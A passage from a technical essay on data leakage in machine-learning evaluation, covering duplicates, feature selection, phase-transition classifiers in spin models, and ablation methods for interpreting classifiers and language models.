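*Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) describes a collection of cheese photographs taken from shops' websites. After a random split of the files, 60.5% of the test images had a pixel-identical copy in the training set. A fine-tuned network correctly classified 43.8% of the images with a copy, but only 28.7% of the others. Its accuracy on the whole test set would be about 38%, nine points higher than on the images without a copy. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, since photographs that many shops reuse could also be easier to recognise.

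Near-duplicates are harder to find. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a standard set of scanned documents, 35.2% of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The share is 82% for specifications and 69% for invoices, because organisations reuse the same templates. The validation set overlaps with the training set by almost the same amount as the test set, so the overlap comes from the collection itself rather than an unlucky split.

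Training and test examples can also be related without being copies. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, predicted psychological test scores from brain scans in a dataset that includes siblings. The predictions appeared more accurate when siblings could be split between the training and test sets than when families were kept together. Simulated magnets can have the same problem. A Monte Carlo simulation usually makes each configuration by altering the previous one, so configurations saved close together are nearly alike. Using separate simulations for training and testing avoids this.

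### Preprocessing fitted on all the data

Suppose a dataset has 20 examples, each with a label and 1,000 yes-or-no features, all set by coin flips. About six of the features will match at least 16 of the 20 labels by chance. If a researcher picks these six and only then sets aside five examples for testing, each feature will average at least 80% accuracy on the test examples, even though its true accuracy on new examples is 50%. If the researcher instead picked the features using only the other 15 examples, their test accuracy would be 50% on average.

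Sasse and colleagues cite a study that reported 91% accuracy in predicting suicidality in young people from brain scans. The journal retracted it because its feature selection was prone to leakage.

Steps that don't use the labels, such as rescaling a feature with the mean of the whole dataset, are also leakage in principle, but their effect is usually tiny. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reports 600 comparisons across eight datasets and three types of classifier, each of which trained the same model on the same split with and without one leak.

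| Leak | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Rescaling with all the data | −0.0001 |
| Filling in missing values with all the data | −0.0011 |
| Copying 20% of the test examples into training | +0.0152 |
| Selecting features with all the labels | +0.0193 |
| Target encoding with all the labels | +0.0242 |

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of its members. Sharma used random categories, so any consistent improvement had to come from the leak. The gain for logistic regression was 0.059 with about two examples per category and 0.006 with about fifty. It shrank because a test example's own label makes up half of the average in a category of two but only 2% in a category of fifty.

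In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found a similar pattern in 2,047 datasets, where no label-free step raised AUROC by more than 0.005. Feature selection added 0.018 when there was more than one feature for every ten examples, and almost nothing at more typical ratios. Among the leaks with the largest average effects at ordinary dataset sizes, choosing a model by its test score added 0.040 and reporting the best of ten random seeds added 0.045. Choosing a probe's layer by its test score is the same mistake as choosing a model that way. Both studies used tabular data and mostly conventional classifiers, so the exact figures may not apply to neural networks trained on images or activations.

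### By-products of how the data were collected

A classifier can also learn differences in how researchers obtained each class. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited a widely used set of brain scans that combines several older collections. The scans without tumours came from one source and those with tumours from others. A model given only file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, separated the two classes with a balanced accuracy of 0.959 (the average of the accuracies on each class, so chance is 0.5). The image classifier ResNet-50 scored 0.967, and the best network scored 0.989.

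The networks never received the file properties, but different scanners and compression settings leave traces in the pixels. The comparison shows that information about the source is nearly enough to solve the task. Neither the comparison nor the networks' scores show whether the networks used that information.

The same dataset also shows that a stable score proves little. Of the test images, 28.8% had a near-identical twin in the training set, yet removing them raised balanced accuracy slightly, by 0.009 on average. The networks may not have memorised individual scans, or the twins may have been harder images, which would hide an effect of memorisation. Vangala and colleagues tried to check this with two pretrained models that had not been trained on these scans, but the twins were easier for one model and harder for the other. Either way, deduplication leaves the link between source and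 diagnosis in place.

In the same file-property test on a set of chest X-rays, the model scored 0.992 on held-out parts of the training set but 0.496 on the official test set. Unlike in the brain scans, the by-product did not carry over to the test images, so a network that relied on it would have failed visibly. A lie detector trained on true and false statements from different sources could similarly learn to tell the sources apart instead of detecting lies.

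### Labels that contain the threshold

Carrasquilla and Melko labelled their Ising configurations using the known critical temperature, which Kim and Kim describe as "given for the supervision". In *Machine learning dynamical phase transitions in complex networks*, Ni, Tang and colleagues (2019) measured how much the choice of boundary matters. They simulated an epidemic among 1,000 individuals with ten contacts each. The disease persists instead of dying out when the ratio of infection rate to recovery rate exceeds a critical value of about 0.105. A neural network with 100 hidden units learned to separate the two phases.

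When the researchers moved the boundary between the labels, for example to 0.1025, the rate at which the network's output crossed one half moved with it. That rate therefore partly reflected the boundary they had chosen.

Leaving out the data near the threshold helped, but only when the gap was centred on the true value. When Ni and colleagues shifted the gap, the estimate shifted too. This weakens some of the evidence from the Ising model. Wetzel and Scherzer left out temperatures from 1.6 to 2.9, a gap centred on 2.25, which is exactly where their energy network's score crossed one half. Alamino's result is more convincing, because the estimate was 2.26 even though the gap was centred on 2.5.

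The practice continues in *Deep Learning of the Biswas-Chatterjee-Sen Model* (2025), which studies a model of opinion formation where noise destroys consensus. The training labels give the phase of each configuration, and the paper concludes that the network "accurately identifies the critical point" on the square lattice. But assigning those labels requires knowing the critical noise level in advance. *Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Learning Applied to the Majority Vote Model* (2025) includes a better test on a similar model. A network trained on square lattices was applied to triangular lattices, whose critical noise level was not in the training labels. The crossing approached the correct level as the lattice grew.

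Another option is to avoid phase labels altogether. Kashiwa, Kikuchi and Tomiya (2018), in *Phase transition encoded in neural network*, trained networks to identify the temperature of an Ising configuration from a list of 20. The labels did not mark a phase boundary, yet the average weights in the last layer of a simple network changed sharply near the critical temperature. That network relied on magnetization and identified the correct temperature only 16.8% of the time. A convolutional network that relied on energy reached 35.9%, still short of the theoretical limit of 40.1%, but its weights showed the transition less clearly.

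### Vortices in the XY model

In the two-dimensional XY model, each spin is an arrow that can point in any direction in the plane. A pair of neighbours with angles θ₁ and θ₂ contributes −cos(θ₁ − θ₂) to the energy, so neighbours tend to align. Vortices drive the model's BKT transition, which occurs at a temperature of about 0.893.

A vortex is a point around which the arrows make a full turn. You can find one by going around a square of four sites and adding up the changes in angle, always counting the shorter way round. If the arrows point at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, each step is +90°, including the last one from 270° back to 0°. The total is 360°, so the square contains a vortex. The reverse order gives −360°, an antivortex, and a square with neither gives zero. Without the shorter-way rule, the last step would count as −270° and every total would be zero.

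At low temperatures, vortices and antivortices stay bound in pairs. At the transition the pairs separate, and the directions of distant arrows quickly become unrelated.

Magnetization is the length of the average arrow. In an infinite XY system it is zero at every temperature above zero, so it cannot distinguish the phases. In a finite system it is not zero, and at the transition it falls only as L^(−1/8), where L is the side of the grid, so halving it would take a grid 256 times as wide. Every grid that researchers can simulate therefore has substantial magnetization in the cold phase.

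In *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, Beach, Golubeva and Melko (2018) tested whether networks would learn the vortices or the magnetization. They simulated grids from 8 by 8 to 64 by 64 at 64 temperatures, with separate configurations for training and testing. They labelled the configurations at every grid size using the transition temperature of an infinite grid, 0.893.

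They compared a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units with a convolutional network. The input was either the raw angles or the vorticity, which records whether each small square contains a vortex, an antivortex or neither. They trained each network ten times per grid size and recorded the temperature at which its output crossed one half.

In theory, the apparent transition temperature of a finite grid is higher than the infinite-size value by an amount proportional to 1/(ln L)². Increasing L from 8 to 64 only reduces this difference to a quarter. The table shows the estimates after extrapolation to infinite size.

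| Input | One hidden layer | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Raw angles | 1.08 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.03 |
| Vorticity | 0.91 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.03 |

The convolutional network trained on raw angles gave an estimate about one error bar from the known value of 0.893, and its accuracy kept rising with grid size. But its estimates at different sizes showed no clear trend. Training on vorticity also gave an estimate about one error bar away, and in that case the estimates at different sizes moved toward the known value roughly as the theory predicts.

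To explain these measurements, Beach and colleagues speculate that the convolutional network learned a separate magnetization cutoff for each grid size. Each size had its own network, and the labels always changed at a temperature of 0.893. A network could therefore reproduce the labels by setting its cutoff at the typical magnetization of its own grid at that temperature. The networks' outputs would then cross one half near 0.893 at every size because the labels put the boundary there.

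The researchers also tried learning by confusion. With raw angles on the largest grid, the network reached more than 98.5% accuracy for every trial boundary below the transition. This fits their explanation but doesn't single out magnetization, because magnetization and energy both change steadily with temperature in that range. Plotting the network's scores against the magnetization of individual configurations would have been a more direct test.

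The vorticity result also needs some caution because the labels again contained 0.893, so an estimate close to that value is weak evidence. The trend across sizes is more informative, since the labels were the same at every size and could not have produced it. But the trend doesn't show what the network computed. Beach and colleagues point out that the network might have counted vortices without detecting whether they were paired. In learning by confusion, accuracy with vorticity peaked near a temperature of 1, closer to the peak of the heat capacity than to the transition.

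### A network that could find vortices but didn't

Beach and colleagues then built a network whose first three layers could calculate vorticity from raw angles. They trained it in three ways: with those layers fixed at the correct weights, starting from the correct weights, and starting from random weights.

On grids smaller than 16 by 16, the fixed version had by far the highest loss, so vortices were a poor basis for classification. From about 32 by 32, or roughly 1,000 spins, the fixed version did best. The version that started from the correct weights kept them on these larger grids but drifted away from them on small ones. The randomly initialised version never learned anything resembling vortices, even on grids where they would have lowered its loss.

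*Learning thermodynamics and topological order of the 2D XY model* (2024) notes that supervised networks can classify the phases if researchers supply the vortices or customise the network. Principal component analysis, a simpler method, does not detect vortices, and according to the same paper its apparent phase boundary is a crossover above the true transition. In *Machine-Learning Detection of the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless Transition*, Miyajima and Mochizuki (2023) trained a convolutional network on vortex configurations from the XY model and applied it to a related magnet. Its estimate agreed well with conventional calculations, although the labels did not contain the second magnet's transition temperature.

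### Why the usual tests miss it

Magnetization counts as leakage in the XY model because the claim concerns a transition in the infinite system, where magnetization is zero. It is a real property of every finite grid rather than an error in the data, and it predicts the label well in both the training and test configurations. A network that uses it can therefore score well on new configurations of the same size. Larger grids don't solve the problem either, because magnetization shrinks slowly and fluctuates less as the grid grows.

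Researchers can't delete magnetization as they would a file name, because it is a property of all the spins together. Beach and colleagues became suspicious because they knew from theory how the estimates should change with system size, but most datasets have no such theory.

### Faulty training data can hide a real transition

Leakage makes a classifier look better than it is, but other data faults can hide a real threshold. Fang, Barzeger and Katzgraber (2020) showed this in *Machine learning in physics* with a spin glass, a magnet whose random interactions make some neighbouring spins tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions. A cold spin glass looks disordered, so they simulated two copies with the same interactions and multiplied their spins site by site. The products are mostly +1 if the copies have settled into the same pattern, and average close to zero at high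 temperatures.

A small convolutional network was trained on spin glasses whose interactions varied in strength, with labels that changed at the known critical temperature of 0.95. It was then tested on spin glasses whose interactions all had the same strength. The score curves for grids with sides of 8 to 16 sites crossed at a temperature of 1.122 ± 0.006, in good agreement with earlier estimates. Because the training labels changed at 0.95, they did not contain this answer.

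Next, the researchers randomly changed 1% of the training labels, and the score curves no longer showed a clear crossing. The clear crossing also disappeared when the labels were correct but the training simulations ran for only half the time they needed to reach equilibrium. A simulation stopped too early still depends on its starting state, so its configurations are not typical of their temperature. Stopping the test simulations too early had a much smaller effect. Someone who saw only the faulty curves could have concluded that the spin glass has no transition.

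The result for wrong labels is surprising, because random errors should do little harm to an ideal classifier. If 1% of labels are flipped at random, the best possible score changes from q to

0.99q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.98q + 0.01.

A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and curves that crossed before still cross at the same temperature. By contrast, the errors that Ni and colleagues introduced were all on one side of the true threshold, so they moved the estimate. The crossing is therefore probably missing in the spin glass because of how this network learned from the wrong labels, not because information about the transition was lost.

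Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have chosen the best settings for the network, and that it may have overfitted. They suggest that cross-validation, a penalty on the weights, or a different activation function or optimiser might change the results. Their experiment shows that getting 1% of the labels wrong can make one particular network miss a transition, but not that a better-tuned network would also miss it.

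## What removing a feature shows

In an ablation, researchers remove or replace a feature, a unit or a direction and measure what changes. For example, deleting a suspicious file name from the input quickly shows whether a classifier depends on it. Researchers use the main kinds of ablation to answer different questions.

| Ablation | What changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The feature becomes 0 in every input | What happens when the feature contributes nothing? |
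| Mean | The feature takes its average value in every input | What happens when the feature no longer varies? |
| Resampling | The feature takes its value from another example | Does the output follow the new value? |
| Shuffling a column | The feature's values trade places across the dataset | How much does performance depend on each example having its own value? |
| Removing a direction | Activations lose their component along that direction | Does the output depend on anything encoded along it? |
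| Removal before retraining | A new classifier learns the task without the feature | Can a classifier of this kind manage without it? |

Retraining without a feature tests whether the feature is necessary for the task, while the other ablations test whether the already trained classifier uses it. A classifier can use a feature that isn't necessary for the task. For example, the mail sorter that works by length alone could only guess if every message had the same length, but a new classifier could still sort the mail by its words.

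### Ablating the two-feature classifier

The earlier two-feature classifier shows how much the choice of test matters. Its features are 3 and 1 for class 1, and −3 and −1 for class 0. Gradient descent brought its weights to 1.5 and 0.5, which gives a margin of 5 on every example. Both features average zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same.

| Change | Margin | Probability of the correct class | Accuracy |
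|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Large feature set to zero | 0.5 | 0.62 | 100% |
| Small feature set to zero | 4.5 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Large feature shuffled | 5 or −4 | 0.99 or 0.02 | 50% |
| Small feature shuffled | 5 or 4 | 0.99 or 0.98 | 100% |
| Retrained without the large feature, same training time | 2.6 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Retrained without the large feature, ten times as long | 5 | 0.99 | 100% |

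Zeroing either feature has no meaningful effect on accuracy, but the large feature accounts for 90% of the margin. Retraining without the large feature restores the lost confidence, so the task doesn't require it. All three findings are correct, but a claim that the large feature is "important" could refer to its effect on accuracy, its share of the margin, or whether the task requires it.

Shuffling lowers accuracy where zeroing does not, because it gives some examples false information instead of only removing the large feature's information. About half the examples receive a large feature from the opposite class, which outweighs the small feature and makes their margin −4.5 + 0.5 = −4. The average margin is still 0.5, as it was after zeroing.

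To remove a direction, researchers subtract the part of each activation vector x that lies along a unit vector u:

x′ = x − (x·u)u.

If u points along the large feature's axis, the margin is again 0.5. If u points along (3, 1), nothing remains and retraining cannot help, because every example is a multiple of (3, 1).

### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour disappears without it. Testing whether the feature is sufficient requires ablating everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives.

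In the two-feature classifier, either feature is sufficient for perfect accuracy, so neither is necessary. Under the XOR rule, the label depends on whether two coordinates differ, so each coordinate is necessary but not sufficient.

In language models, researchers often run these tests by activation patching, which copies internal activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests whether the activations they replace were necessary for the behaviour, while copying normal activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore it.

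Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, ran both kinds of test on the choice between singular and plural verbs. Their units came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For a set of features C, they calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the model's performance when everything outside C has its mean value, m(M) is that of the full model and m(∅) is that of a model with everything ablated. Applied to the margin of the two-feature classifier, this gives 0.9 for the large feature and 0.1 for the small one.

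Marks and colleagues found that about 100 units preserved most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 preserved most of Gemma-2-2B's. With individual neurons, preserving half of the performance took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Ablating just a few of the selected features eliminated the performance. The unit counts are not quite comparable, because some of the units were error terms that contain everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early layers mostly respond to specific words.

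### Choosing the replacement value

Zero has no special meaning for many features. Suppose someone records the large feature as 6 and 0 instead of 3 and −3, and changes the bias to −4.5 so that every prediction stays the same. Setting the feature to zero now gives every example the class 0 value, so the margin of class 1 examples drops to −4 and accuracy falls to 50%. Replacing the feature with its mean, 3, gives a margin of 0.5, the same as setting it to zero did with the original values.

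Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects that this example mixes. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat an input as a different one or put it in a state it never met in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component with the constant that does the least damage:

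a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x; a), M(x)).

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. For the shifted feature, a\* is 3.

They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. The best constant, which optimal ablation uses, contains no more information about the input than the other replacements, so the additional damage from the other methods must come from spoofing. Zero ablation would therefore overstate the importance of a typical component about ninefold. Some spoofing can remain even with the best constant, because any available value may affect the rest of the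 model as if it carried information about the input.

Ablation can also remove too little. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean ablation and resampling delete only information that varies across the dataset. If every prompt is a film review, a component that signals "this is a film review" keeps its usual value after mean ablation.

Repeating the ablation with other replacement values is a simple control. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) did this after setting blocks of weights in Gemma-3-1B to zero. Replacing the weights with the mean of the whole weight matrix disrupted the model's output probabilities by nearly the same amount as zeroing them, with a median difference of about 2%. Using row or column means preserved the ranking of which damage was more harmful, but made the generated text more variable.

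*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the replacement values on a common scale. It pairs each example with a similar one from the opposite class. The dose λ is 1 when a unit keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint between the two examples, and −1 when it has its partner's value. For the large feature, the margin is 0.5 + 4.5λ. Mean ablation is a dose of 0, and shuffling is a random mixture of 1 and −1. Zeroing the shifted feature is a dose of −1 for class 1 and 1 for class 0, which is why it harmed only class 1.

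### Inputs unlike any in training

Many ablations create inputs that could not occur naturally. For example, subtracting the average spin from every site of an Ising grid removes the magnetization, but it also turns a grid with all spins up into a grid of zeros. If accuracy then falls, the cause may be the unnatural input rather than the missing magnetization.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. The researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of an image classifier trained on intact photographs dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original classifier could not use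 it.

Their method, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important from both training and test data, then trains new classifiers. If accuracy falls further than it does after random deletion, the highly ranked inputs matter for the task. They trained five networks for each setting because retraining gives a slightly different result each time. A single run could be especially misleading in tasks like Zhao and colleagues' addition problem, where training succeeds with some seeds and fails with others.

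Hooker and colleagues used artificial data to test deleting inputs with and without retraining the model. Each example had 16 inputs that shared a source of noise, and only four contained the signal. The researchers deliberately ranked the uninformative inputs as most important. Without retraining, deleting those inputs quickly lowered accuracy, which made the wrong ranking look right. With retraining, accuracy held until only the four informative inputs were left.

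They treat the early drop as a failure of the test that skips retraining, but the original model may have used the uninformative inputs. If one input is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. An input that carries no information about the label by itself can therefore be important to a particular classifier, and retraining would not reveal this if the new classifier can cancel the noise in another way.

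### Correlated features

Shuffling one of two correlated features also creates unnatural inputs. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical dataset that records sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men, and the model's predictions for those records depend on how it extrapolates.

In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of them had a correlation of 0.9. Importance scores from shuffling ranked the correlated pair above the other three in both random forests and small neural networks, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The scores ranked the features correctly in linear models, which extrapolate correctly here because the true rule is linear. When all the features were independent, the rankings from the three types of model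 agreed.

Hooker and Mentch recommend refitting the model without the feature, or shuffling its values only among examples that are otherwise similar. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose further methods that preserve correlations between features. These methods avoid impossible inputs, but when two features contain the same information, they may credit neither feature for it. In the two-feature classifier, examples with the same small feature always have the same large one. Shuffling values among those examples changes nothing, so both features would appear to have no importance.

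Retraining has the same limitation, since a new classifier can rely on whichever feature remains. Removing correlated features together as well as separately avoids this. With both features removed, the two-feature classifier would perform at chance.

A random control should also match the structure of what the ablation removes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted 90% of the area of bird photographs in two random ways and retrained a classifier each time. Accuracy was 62% after they deleted scattered pixels and 5.3% after they deleted a single rectangle. Deleting the compact regions that an explanation highlights could therefore lower accuracy more than deleting scattered random pixels, even if the explanation identified nothing the classifier uses.

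Existing explanations show the same bias. Blurring their importance maps improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the model. A fairer control would delete random regions of the same size and shape.

### Units that compensate

Removing a unit can also change what other units do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model increased another layer's contribution, which made up for part of the loss. The change can be spread across many neurons. In one test in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), the 1,000 neurons that compensated most accounted for only about half of the total change in the final layer's neurons.

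After a unit is removed, the margin may fall by less than that unit contributed, while another unit's contribution rises. A backup unit switching on could produce this pattern, but so could a unit that had been partly cancelling the removed one. Suppose a core unit adds 5 to the margin and a second unit always subtracts 40% of whatever the core adds, so the margin is 5 − 2 = 3. Removing the core unit reduces the margin to zero, a fall of 3 rather than 5. The second unit's contribution rises from −2 to 0, although its rule has not changed.

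Ahmad and colleagues tested this explanation in four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the dose to these core neurons and measured the contribution E of other units, which they had selected because their weights promoted or suppressed words for true and false. The expected relation is a straight line,

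E = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core and γ is negative for a unit that opposes it. A backup that switches on only after a loss should produce a bend instead.

Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the core. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is evidence that the opposition, at least in these units, existed before the ablation. The relationship between dose and contribution could still be a smooth curve, and the straight line fails at doses well beyond −1.

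Ablating a unit at several strengths can reveal effects that a single ablation misses. Another control is to remove the suspected backup along with the original unit. If both can support the behaviour, removing them together should impair it more than the combined effects of removing each one separately.

### Saturated outputs

Saturation can also hide the effect of an ablation. Halving a margin of 10 lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993, and accuracy doesn't change unless the margin changes sign.

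For language models, the corresponding margin is the logit difference, the gap between the scores of two possible words before the scores are converted to probabilities. In the naming task, GPT-2 Small scores the correct name about 3.5 higher than the other on average, according to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A gap of that size makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the other. An intervention that halves a gap of that size would not change any answers.

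The choice of measure can also change which parts of a model look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched activations in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. The last word fragment of the subject's name had a relative importance of 4.33 when measured by probability, but 1.22 when measured by logit difference. Recording the margin alongside probability and accuracy guards against both problems.

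### SHIFT: removing features a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues also used ablation to repair a classifier. Their method, SHIFT, finds the features behind a classifier's predictions and sets to zero those that a person judges irrelevant to the task.

The experiment used short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The classifiers were linear probes on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

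The researchers found 67 influential features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. After looking at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, they judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant. Many of these responded to gender. The table gives test accuracy for profession, how often the same predictions matched gender (ideally 50%), and the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

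| Model and measure (%) | Original | Random features removed | SHIFT | SHIFT, then retrained | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, profession | 61.9 | 61.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Pythia, gender | 87.4 | 87.5 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 49.4 |
| Pythia, worst group | 24.4 | 24.4 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| Gemma, profession | 67.7 | 67.3 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemma, gender | 81.9 | 82.3 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
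| Gemma, worst group | 18.2 | 18.0 | 50.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The ablation shows that the original classifiers relied on the removed features, and retraining shows that a classifier can do the task without them. The retraining result is particularly convincing because gender still predicted every label in the training set. If much usable information about gender had remained in the activations, the new probe would probably have learned to use it again. Zeroing the features had also lowered Gemma's profession accuracy, and retraining restored it.

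Marks and colleagues also removed the same number of randomly chosen features, but this is a weak control because most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any given text, so removing them would do little. A stricter control would remove random features that are as active as the chosen ones. Their comparison with neurons is more informative. Even when they used the balanced labels to find the 55 or 43 neurons most responsible for the gender bias, removing those neurons raised Pythia's profession accuracy only to 75.5% and slightly lowered Gemma's. The neurons were also useful for recognising professions.

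The study covers one pair of professions and depends on human judgement, which can vary between people. *SAEBench* (2025) turned the procedure into an automated benchmark that selects the features with a probe and covers product reviews as well as biographies. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography task using a sparse linear method to find the features. This method matched SHIFT's accuracy with fewer features and much less computing time.

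### Are there hallucination neurons?

SHIFT needed a set of features to remove but did not claim that the set was unique. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that claim. It reported that whether a language model would hallucinate could be predicted from fewer than one in a thousand of its neurons, and that these neurons influence a broader tendency to comply with the user.

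The H-Neurons paper trained a logistic regression on neuron activity during correct and incorrect answers to trivia questions, with an L1 penalty that drives most weights to zero. It called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons". In Gemma-3-4B, these neurons detected hallucinations with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for an equal number of random neurons. But on questions about invented things, the selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B reached only 43.1%, compared with 50.6% for random ones. Amplifying the selected neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions.

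When many neurons are correlated, an L1 penalty is a poor guide to which ones are special. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 across them. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, so it is 2 whether the weights are 2 and 0 or 1 and 1. Tiny differences in the data can then determine which neuron the classifier keeps. An L2 penalty adds up the squares, which gives 4 for the uneven split and 2 for the even one, so it favours sharing the weight.

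Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this had happened in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They sampled ten answers to each question from Gemma 3 4B and kept only the questions whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. They then repeated the neuron selection, from 348,160 neurons, on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Neurons selected | With a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | Overlap between resampled datasets | Also top-ranked with an L2 penalty |
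|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches (NQ-Open) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The overlap is the number of neurons that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either. For two sets of ten, an overlap of 0.47 means that they share about six. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute that the classifier did not select. It would help to know how many randomly chosen neurons also have such a substitute, but the instability under resampling and the disagreement with the L2 ranking also suggest that other neurons could have been selected instead.

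Detection still worked, with an AUROC of 0.811 on general trivia and 0.974 on biomedical questions, but only 0.628 on web searches. The biomedical and web-search selections shared no neurons, yet the web-search probe reached 0.809 on the biomedical questions, so different neurons can evidently carry much of the same signal.

Cavus and colleagues set nine selected neurons to zero, which lowered accuracy on general trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Ablating random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so ablating the selected neurons reduced accuracy by only one percentage point more. They report a significant effect, but their test compares the ablated model with the intact one, not with the random control.

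The direction of the change is also surprising, because removing neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. The scoring may have counted refusals as wrong, so a model that guessed less could score lower. Or the ablation may have slightly damaged the model in general, which Cavus and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. They also propose a stricter control, ablating neurons highly correlated with the selected ones, but have not yet run it. If those neurons have the same effect, the original selection is one sample from a larger group with that effect.

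### Tracing what a probe responds to

A feature can strongly affect a probe's score without distinguishing the probe's two classes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports an example found while tracing probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

Each probe was the difference between the average activations of two classes. To trace its score, the researchers replaced parts of Gemma-2-2B with transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with sparse features. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the probe score and, separately, to the model's next word.

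For toxicity, removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next word in any test prompt. Removing those that appeared only in the next word's graph changed the word every time but left the score at 101.8. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 but also changed the next word in 25% of cases.

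These results show that a model can represent a concept through features that have little effect on its next word. However, some separation was likely because the researchers chose each group for its influence on one output and excluded features that strongly influenced the other. Removing equally sized groups of random active features would show how much of the separation the selection does not explain.

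The sentiment probe was trained on positive and negative film reviews. Its most informative feature was present in 87 of 100 prompts and fired almost equally on both classes. Palit and colleagues conclude that the feature detects the language of film reviews rather than whether a review is favourable.

"Informative" here means useful for predicting the size of the probe's score, not the review's class. Suppose the probe adds 4 to a review's score if the feature is present and 2 if the review is positive. With the feature present, positive reviews score 6 and negative ones score 4, so a cutoff of 5 separates them. Setting the feature to zero lowers the scores to 2 and 0, so every review counts as negative and accuracy falls to 50%. The feature looks essential, but it carries no information about sentiment, and moving the cutoff to 1 would restore perfect accuracy.

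Comparing the feature's activity on positive and negative reviews would expose the mistake. Mean ablation would too, because it replaces the feature's activity with its average and so leaves a constant contribution in place. Keeping only this feature would show that it can't separate the two classes.

The label "film-review language" is uncertain, because an appendix identifies the feature as the one that Palit and colleagues elsewhere describe as a detector of expletives and slurs in the toxicity probe. The feature was the best predictor in a weak model. The presence or absence of individual features explained at most 23% of the variation in the sentiment score, and only 8% at the layer where the researchers traced the probe. The score may therefore depend mostly on how strongly features fire or how they combine, which a list of the features present cannot capture.

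## Testing on conditions kept out of training

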